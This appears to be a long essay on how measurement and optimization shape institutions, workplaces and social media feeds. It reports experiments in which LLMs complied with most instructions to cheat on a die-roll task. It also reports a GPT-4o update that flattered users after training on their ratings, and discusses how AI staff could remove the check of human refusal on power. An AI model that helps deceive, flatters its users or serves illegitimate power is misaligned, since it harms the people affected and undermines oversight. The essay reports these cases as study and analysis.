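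Here the metric was very close to the goal, because Britain needed ships to arrive and the analysts counted losses. Results came back within weeks, and people reporting sinkings had little reason to invent them.

The analysts could also challenge a bad measure. Philip Morse and George Kimball, in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), describe a dispute over anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were there to protect the ships, but they looked like a waste of equipment because they shot down very few planes. An office with orders to maximise planes shot down would have removed them. Yet among ships attacked from the air, about 10% of those that fired their guns sank, compared with 25% of those that did not.

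### Counting the war in Vietnam

Robert McNamara had worked as a statistician for the US Army Air Forces and run the Ford Motor Company before he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Vietnam had no stable front line to measure progress by, so the military counted enemy dead, which Campbell later used as an example of a corrupted measure. The military judged commanders by numbers that their own units supplied. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed fellow generals for *The War Managers* (1977), most said the body count was often inflated. An accurate count would not have been much better, because it would still have left out how many new fighters the enemy could recruit and whom the villagers supported.

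In 1972 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the underlying mistake, now known as the McNamara fallacy, as a slide in four steps:

1. People measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes.
2. They ignore what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. They assume that what is hard to measure isn't important.
4. They conclude that it doesn't exist.

The Pentagon stopped short of this extreme. From 1967, its Hamlet Evaluation System had American advisers report every month on security and development in thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets. In a later version, the advisers answered detailed questions and a computer combined their answers into a grade, which made it harder for them to inflate their own progress.

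Decades later, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used these grades to test whether bombing worked. They couldn't simply compare bombed and unbombed hamlets, because the military bombed places that were already insecure. But the computer calculated each security score as a decimal and then rounded it, and planners used the rounded grade to allocate air strikes. Hamlets just below and just above a cut-off such as 3.5 were nearly identical, yet those below it received the worse grade and more bombs. Later differences between the two groups therefore show the effect of the bombing.

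Bombing strengthened the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced civic life outside the communist movement. Strictly, this result applies only to hamlets near the cut-offs, but it suggests a loop in which a poor grade brought bombs, the bombs made the hamlet less secure, and the next grade could bring more bombs. A more honest grade would not have fixed this, because the mistake was in how the military responded to it. The convoy analysts had checked whether a policy achieved its aim. The Pentagon collected the data for a similar check, but two economists carried out this one only half a century later.

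### When software holds the watch

Taylor's methods spread less widely than his fame suggests, partly because measurement was expensive. Drury reported that, by a common estimate in 1915, only 50,000 people worked under scientific management. A sample instruction card from Bethlehem divided work into pieces of ten minutes or more. Drury thought close supervision of a worker's movements was rarely worth the money outside very repetitive jobs.

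Software has removed most of that cost. In algorithmic management, programs assign, time, assess or pay for work that a supervisor used to oversee. A warehouse worker's scanner records the time of every item as a by-product of the job, and a ride-hailing app does the same for every trip.

The evidence on injuries is worrying but disputed. In *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also cited an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and used outdated documents, and that a later internal review had found the study unsound. Comparing Amazon with the industry average also can't isolate the effect of software, because warehouses differ in what they handle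 and how.

Turnover makes such figures harder to interpret. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had been losing hourly workers at a rate of about 150% a year even before the pandemic. People leave warehouse jobs for many reasons, but a firm that can replace staff so quickly can keep a target that most people could not sustain, much as Taylor kept only the one man in eight who could meet his. The target will then look reasonable when judged by the workers who remain.

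The evidence on pay is better. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip, drivers earned less per hour and Uber kept a larger share of the fare. Pay also became less predictable, and drivers waited longer between jobs. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. The before-and-after comparison may also reflect other changes in the market, such as more drivers competing for trips.

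The largest change since Midvale and Vietnam is in who produces the numbers. Machinists could hide how fast they were able to work, and officers could report enemy deaths that never happened. A scanner makes both kinds of deception harder. That helps when false reports would hide failure, but secrecy had also protected the machinists from a pace they had no say in. Targets can also change much faster. Watertown's managers spent about two years preparing before offering the first bonus, whereas an app can change the terms with every trip.

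Workers can still correct the numbers if they can get them. The Uber drivers used their legal right to request their own data, and researchers checked the effect of the new pricing within about two years, while Taylor's pig-iron figures went uncorrected for far longer. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota they must meet. When the state fined Amazon in 2024 for failing to do so, the company answered that it has no fixed quotas and judges each person over time against the performance of the whole site. If so, the target rises whenever everyone speeds up, and a worker may have no number to dispute.

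## What do human discretion and friction do inside institutions?

Institutions measure some workers, such as Taylor's machinists and Amazon's warehouse workers. Other employees make decisions about other people, such as whether to grant a benefit, write a ticket or turn down a claim. The argument that AI makes institutions optimize harder depends on these employees holding their institutions back, so it matters how much they do this and who gains from it.

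### Why officials end up making policy

The standard account is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which studies teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or punishments. Most of them trained to respond to individuals, but they have far too many cases to do so. They therefore sort people into types and invent shortcuts for each.

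Suppose a proper check of a hardship claim takes 40 minutes and an official has only 15 for each one. If she checks only the claims with missing paperwork, her routine becomes a rule that determines who gets the money, though no legislature passed it. Lipsky argued that such routines, added together, effectively become public policy.

Lipsky did not think discretion always produced humane results. At best, officials find a fair way to process people in bulk, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Prison guards wrote up inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean little more than a look the guard disliked. Friction can also serve the agency at the citizen's expense. Lipsky took seriously the view that welfare offices keep down the number of people who seek help, since a long queue can be enough to deter them even when staff rarely tell anyone not to apply.

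### Where the discretion goes

Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". One Dutch agency had already gone a long way towards doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the Dutch offices for student grants and traffic fines through three stages.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
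|---|---|---|---|
| What computers do | Store data | Assess cases from data that staff enter | Run the whole process |
| Human part in a routine case | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' room for judgement | Ample | Little | None |

At the street-level stage, grant officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

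Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the data from forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the agency used income figures from the tax authority.

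Somebody still has to define the vague terms in the law and choose which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis found that this power had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, whose choices apply to everyone at once. In one case, an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-finance software. A caseworker who misread the rules would have affected far fewer students. But correcting one program is much easier than retraining hundreds of caseworkers.

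When an agency buys an LLM, some of its discretion passes to the developer. The Dutch programs followed rules that people had written for that purpose. An LLM's output depends on whatever judgement its developer trained into it, and the developer may never have heard of the agency. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn that such a system may favour its provider's interests, and that the provider could go bankrupt or drop the product.

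### Four things staff do besides process cases

**Officials with discretion can notice unusual cases.** Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the prosecutor to lower the fine. A new law then fixed the fine whatever the circumstances, cameras recorded the offence, and the collection agency had no way to take a missing sign into account. Conventional automation removes this ability because a program checks only what its designers thought to include. An LLM could restore some of it by identifying unusual circumstances in the driver's letter, but the agency would still have to let it act on them.

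Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people. Soldiers and police can refuse orders individually or as a unit, and a government may lose their support if it badly harms the population it recruits them from. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

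When AI replaces human staff, an institution loses their ability to refuse orders unless someone designs the AI to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find this attractive, because properly controlled AI staff would not take bribes, build rival power bases or challenge orders out of conviction. They concede that such a state might have less petty corruption, lower crime and better services. However, replacing officials with AI would remove conscientious officials as well as corrupt ones.

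A clerk who helped carry out an unlawful policy can later describe it to a journalist or testify about it in court. Automation reduces the number of people who know enough to do this, although it may leave better evidence. Schmitz and Bryson count complete, searchable records among the main benefits of going digital, but add that digital systems do not automatically keep the right records or protect them from alteration. The institution also controls access to its records, whereas a clerk can talk without its permission.

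**Slowing things down.** Delay limits how many people a mistake reaches before someone corrects it. Its absence is part of why errors did so much harm in automated schemes such as Australia's Robodebt. Automation removes delay more reliably than it removes the other three, because institutions usually buy the software for speed. But delay is also the easiest of the four to restore. A law can require 30 days between a notice and a deduction, whether a clerk or a program wrote the notice.

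### What happens when someone asks for a lie

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues, introduced earlier, measure refusal directly. The ten die rolls added up to 35 and each reported point paid one cent, so an honest person made 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes made 60.

Some participants had to hand the reporting to a program. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die shows a two, and about 50% were honest when they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example data. By comparison, 95% were honest when they reported for themselves, and 15% were honest with the dial. The researchers explain the differences by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction spares them from spelling out what they want.

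Vague instructions are a problem for institutions that manage by target, because a target is itself a vague instruction. A manager can tell a debt-collection team to recover 20% more without saying how. If the team is made up of people, some may ask how, or refuse to do what the manager evidently has in mind.

In the comparison of human agents with LLMs, 390 participants wrote the instructions and 975 others carried them out. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the instructions that asked for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The gap in compliance between people and machines remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and machines those written for people, so differences in wording don't explain it.

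In the tax version of the experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. They did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. They reported wanting machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, and humans 85.0%.

A warning that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the other three models still mostly complied with requests to cheat in the die game. Only the explicit ban in the user's instruction made all four mostly refuse. An institution that relied on such bans would have to foresee each form of cheating and want to prevent it. The second condition may be harder to meet, since participants in a supplementary study preferred dishonest agents when they could choose an agent on its past record.

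The human agents in these experiments were strangers online who lost only a small bonus by refusing. The results show that humans often refuse when they have little to lose. People working in a company or a ministry generally have more to lose, and an employee with a mortgage might well comply more often.

### The case against discretion

Judges have a great deal of discretion in setting bail, and they do not use it very well. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released, the only risk New York law told judges to consider.

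Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare the algorithm with judges. But some judges are more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to them more or less by chance, so the researchers could compare lenient judges' cases with stricter judges' cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and then compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

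In simulations, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' usual decisions, also did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the case-to-case variation in their decisions was noise.

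Asylum decisions can be even less consistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Officials who can waive fines can also take bribes to do so. Staff shortages leave people waiting months for money they need immediately. Officials can also refuse good orders as well as bad ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples who were legally entitled to them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions at comparable agencies rose strongly once expert systems fully supported those decisions.

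The bail result comes from a simulation, and judges may reasonably care about things the algorithm ignored, such as whether a defendant has children at home, but it is still strong evidence against leaving routine predictions to unaided judgement. It has much less bearing on refusal and testimony, because the study assumes that the institution's aim is legitimate and compares only how well judges and the algorithm predict. A judge who is mediocre at predicting who will return to court may still rule the whole policy unlawful.

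### Does it follow that AI destroys institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over a task stop learning how to do it. They also argue that it cuts out the moments of reflection and dispute in which an institution discovers that a rule is wrong, and that it isolates colleagues from one another.

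One of their examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a computer warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. They say a machine has nothing at stake and no motive to challenge the hierarchy. Petrov was courageous, but he is famous because he was unusual, and we can't tell from his story how often officers in his position simply pass the warning on.

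Their three premises are plausible as tendencies, but the conclusion needs two further claims: that these losses outweigh whatever AI improves, and that institutions will fail to respond. Hartzog and Silbey make the second claim harder to defend by describing the ability to adapt as institutions' real superpower. In their example, commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts if they trained students on the companies' platforms, and universities built free public databases instead.

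They reply that safeguards tend to get watered down wherever people are under pressure to save time or money. That is often true, but it blames the pressure, which varies a great deal between a court and a debt collector. Their thesis is instead that AI does the damage by design, even in its best uses.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In an abstract included in the Indisputably blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they implicitly compare it with institutions that work as they should. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed AI advice may be no advice at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, finds this somewhat beside the point. He suggests that precaution makes more sense than weighing costs and benefits if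 the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. He also doubts that AI is the original cause, and compares it to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea that AI inevitably destroys accountability. They argue that when no one can be held responsible for what a system does, it is because people designed the system and the organisation that way. They recommend keeping clear lines of human responsibility, making sure that staff can check whether the AI works, and keeping AI out of places where it would undermine the agency's purpose. But they share one of Hartzog and Silbey's worries. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that civil servants' differing moral outlooks correct one another and make it possible to question an order or blow the whistle. Better information processing cannot replace this variety, and using the same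 few AI systems across a government threatens it.

### Can an AI model refuse?

Some developers are trying to train AI models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, which it uses in training. The constitution says that such power grabs have always needed "many hands", meaning soldiers, officials and others willing to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI might remove a check. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these hands and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

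This covers only part of what human staff do. The passage is about illegitimate concentrations of power, which doesn't include an agency wording its debt letters a little too harshly. The constitution also tells Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. A model may also see too little to object. Someone can ask it to match two lists of names without saying what the result is for, while a clerk in the same office would probably learn the purpose from colleagues.

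Whether an AI refuses also depends on its developer. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models but not to every specialised one, and other companies can train their models differently. An institution that meets a refusal can switch supplier, or take a model whose weights are public and train the refusal out. People who refuse can be replaced too. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the army replaced him and sent the troops in. But replacing a general takes time and may alarm other officers, while changing a software supplier attracts much less attention.

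Replacing several people with identical copies of a model can also make fraud more likely to succeed. Suppose a fraud needs three people to cooperate, and each goes along with it 42% of the time, as the human agents did in the die experiment. If they decide independently, the fraud succeeds about 7% of the time. If three copies of a model always decide alike and comply 93% of the time, it succeeds 93% of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so 7% is too low, but the difference would still be large.

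The same uniformity could make AI a better check than people. If a developer trains a model to refuse reliably, every copy refuses, whereas no army has ever had all its soldiers refuse. But the developer would then have a veto over whatever a government does with the developer's model, even though voters did not choose the developer.

### Do human reviewers overrule the machine?

Many laws and company policies require a person to approve what software recommends. For example, a doctor may have to sign an insurer's denial. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also thought the policies made matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems.

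From 2014, software in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The clerks had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react, and tended to believe that the computer was objective. Whether this was too few changes depends on how often the software was wrong. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, at least four errors in five would stand.

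Judges behave differently, perhaps because nobody can easily discipline them for disagreeing. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018) found that the requirement had only a small effect on how many defendants judges released, and that the effect faded as they returned to their old habits.

Overruling an algorithm often doesn't improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

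The best evidence for human review comes from a software glitch in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who answer a child-abuse hotline there see a risk score for each call, and for a time the system displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the glitch, but they could also draw on the caller's account and the family's records.

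## What does optimizing for engagement do to the users of platforms?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could overrule a score that looked wrong, but nobody does this for the scores that rank posts in a social media feed. Software scores the available posts for each user and shows the ones that score highest. The scores mostly predict engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and time spent. Platforms depend on advertising, so more engagement usually means more revenue.

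### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A ranking system therefore has to discard nearly everything. It typically works in four steps:

1. It removes illegal material and gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows.
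2. For each candidate, a model predicts the chance that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. The system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score and inserts advertisements.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
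| Provocative | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94 |

The provocative post scores more than twice as high as the mild one, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If comments counted the same as likes, the mild post would score higher, 0.11 to 0.07. The provocative post ranks first only when a comment is worth more than three likes. A few employees choose how much a comment is worth, and their choice shapes everyone's feed.

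Real platforms have used weights like these. In 2018 Facebook introduced a formula meant to encourage conversation between friends. It gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Comments were a proxy for worthwhile conversation, but arguments produce comments too. Twitter, now called X, published code in 2023 that gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In the code X released in January 2026, a transformer (the type of model behind LLMs) makes the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted sum.

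### Do users want what the ranking picks?

A person's feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking favours them or because the person follows angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

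The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. (Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Participants liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so the feed increased engagement while showing people political tweets they liked less.

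Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the tweets users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Building feeds from what people say they want would remove some of the anger but might also show them less of the other side's views, although the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

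Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with what people say they care about. They asked 715 American users how much they valued 19 things, such as tradition and caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, at −0.23. For Republicans the correlation was −0.04, and it was slightly positive in a replication.

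Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward things that didn't, presumably because they were arguing. A formula that counts one reply as equal to many likes would then show people more of what they argue with. The study found this pattern only in replies, and on average only among Democrats, so Stanford University's summary for the public, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes too far in stating that users engage more with content they disagree with. The evidence on replies is also thin. The study recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and since replies made up 6.8% of engagement, there were probably about 65 of them. The researchers say a causal test is still needed.

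### Does ranking change what people think?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing people's real X feeds affects their attitudes, without X's cooperation. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American volunteers installed a browser extension. An LLM flagged political posts in their feeds that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. After three days of normal use, the extension either moved these posts down the feed or added more of them for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

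People who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare shifts of this size to about three years of change in American public opinion. The confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. Changes in anger and sadness showed up while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards.

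In the experiment, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones, which complicates the idea that engagement rewards hostility itself. The preprint also found no significant change in time spent or likes. The final version appeared in *Science* in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. If so, a platform that ranks strictly by engagement has a small incentive not to rank hostile posts lower.

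A trial on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, went further because the researchers controlled the whole algorithm. They randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that limited the reach of extreme and very frequent posters. The results appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky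 more than people with the engagement feed.

### Why did the Facebook studies find nothing?

During the 2020 election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics run large experiments on both. The academics replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. The chronological feed reduced engagement, which confirms that ranking raises it. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

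The results differ partly because the researchers changed and measured different things. A chronological feed still includes hostile posts by the accounts a user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of one kind of post. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt right after reading a tweet. The Meta studies measured general attitudes weeks or months later, and a person's politics can stay the same even when individual tweets annoy them.

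Another possibility is that ranking has effects that persist after it is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it changed none of these opinions, much as in the Meta studies. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

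This is a good explanation for why removing a ranked feed might have no effect even if adding one did. But only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on hostility between the parties in either direction, so their results don't simply confirm those of Piccardi and colleagues.

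Small effects are also easy to miss. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026), the largest test of alternative feeds, changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that promoted, for example, constructive posts, reliable news, or posts that an LLM predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent about 19 more seconds a day on X, 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

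These results will disappoint anyone who hoped to repair politics by re-ranking posts. Stray and colleagues think a platform could achieve more by making the change itself, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change people's incentives for what to write. Nearly all of these experiments also leave those incentives unchanged. If ranking rewards outrage, people who want an audience will learn to write outraged posts, and the control group will see those posts too.

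The experiments also compare ranking by engagement only with chronological order or a gentler algorithm, never with human editors told to maximize engagement. That missing comparison matters for the argument about AI, because a tabloid editor whose job depends on circulation might well choose the provocative story too, but can't choose a different front page for every reader.

### Chatbots trained on approval

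A feed can only pick from what people have written, but training a chatbot on users' reactions can shape every sentence it writes, as in the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment with simulated audiences.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an explanation the following week. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

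Before the launch, OpenAI's usual measurements looked good, and users in a trial release seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, so it weighed their vague concern against the favourable results and decided to launch. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would block future launches over such concerns even when the metrics looked good.

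This is the company's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it ignored its testers. The company corrected the problem very quickly, partly because the flattery was so blatant that users posted examples online. A milder version might have kept its good ratings for months. The equivalent problem is harder to spot on a feed, because each user sees only their own feed and has nothing to compare it with.

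### The lawsuits against Meta and YouTube

American courts have taken up lawsuits over teenagers' mental health and the features that keep them online, such as autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling. The feed experiments, by contrast, mostly measured adults' politics.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as KGM. She claimed that addiction to social media worsened her mental health problems, according to Newswav's *Meta, TikTok settle bombshell case over children’s mental health crisis*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March and imposed $375 million in penalties.

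The largest case began in October 2023, when a group of states sued Meta, accusing it of designing features that encouraged compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products even when this harmed them. He told the court that Meta earns nothing once a user puts the app down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta settled eight days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

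Reports put the settlement at anything from $12.1 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the figures in the court documents:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual payments | $11.66 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
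| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten conditional payments | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) gives roughly the guaranteed total, while most other reports give the maximum. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the sum to about $18 billion. Meta (2026) uses the $18 billion figure, but its breakdown doesn't quite match the court documents, even after allowing for Texas.

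The count of states varies for the same reason. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, for a total of 51 jurisdictions, or 52 with Texas. Florida and New Mexico are not part of it. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* also counts Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but the signed documents do not include them.

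Meta owes the conditional payments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use and the richest of them pay comparable sums. Even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

### What Meta has to change

The design changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states. According to PPC Land and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must:

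- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day in total, unless a parent agrees to more
- block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default
- mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
- interrupt users after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use
- offer a chronological feed without personalization, and a way to turn off autoplay
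- hide the number of likes by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- check ages more reliably, so that a licensed age-checking method mistakes at most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults
- answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours
- pay for an independent auditor, who will publish summaries of the findings.

Most of these terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless the rival platforms join.

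The settlement limits how long teenagers can spend on the feed but doesn't change its scoring formula. A teenager who doesn't choose the chronological feed still gets posts ranked by predicted engagement, for up to two hours. The time counted towards the limit is also a new metric, and it excludes messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more, so Meta now has a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos. The lawyers anticipated some of this, so compilations of short clips don't qualify as long videos, and Meta may not suggest a long video to someone who has just reached the limit.

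EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more will be needed to address how platforms use people's data. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts also continue. The changes are also coming more slowly than OpenAI's fix to its flattering chatbot, which took days. The *Wall Street Journal* published its reports on Instagram and teenage girls in 2021, and many of the changes aren't due until February 2027.

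### Causation and speech

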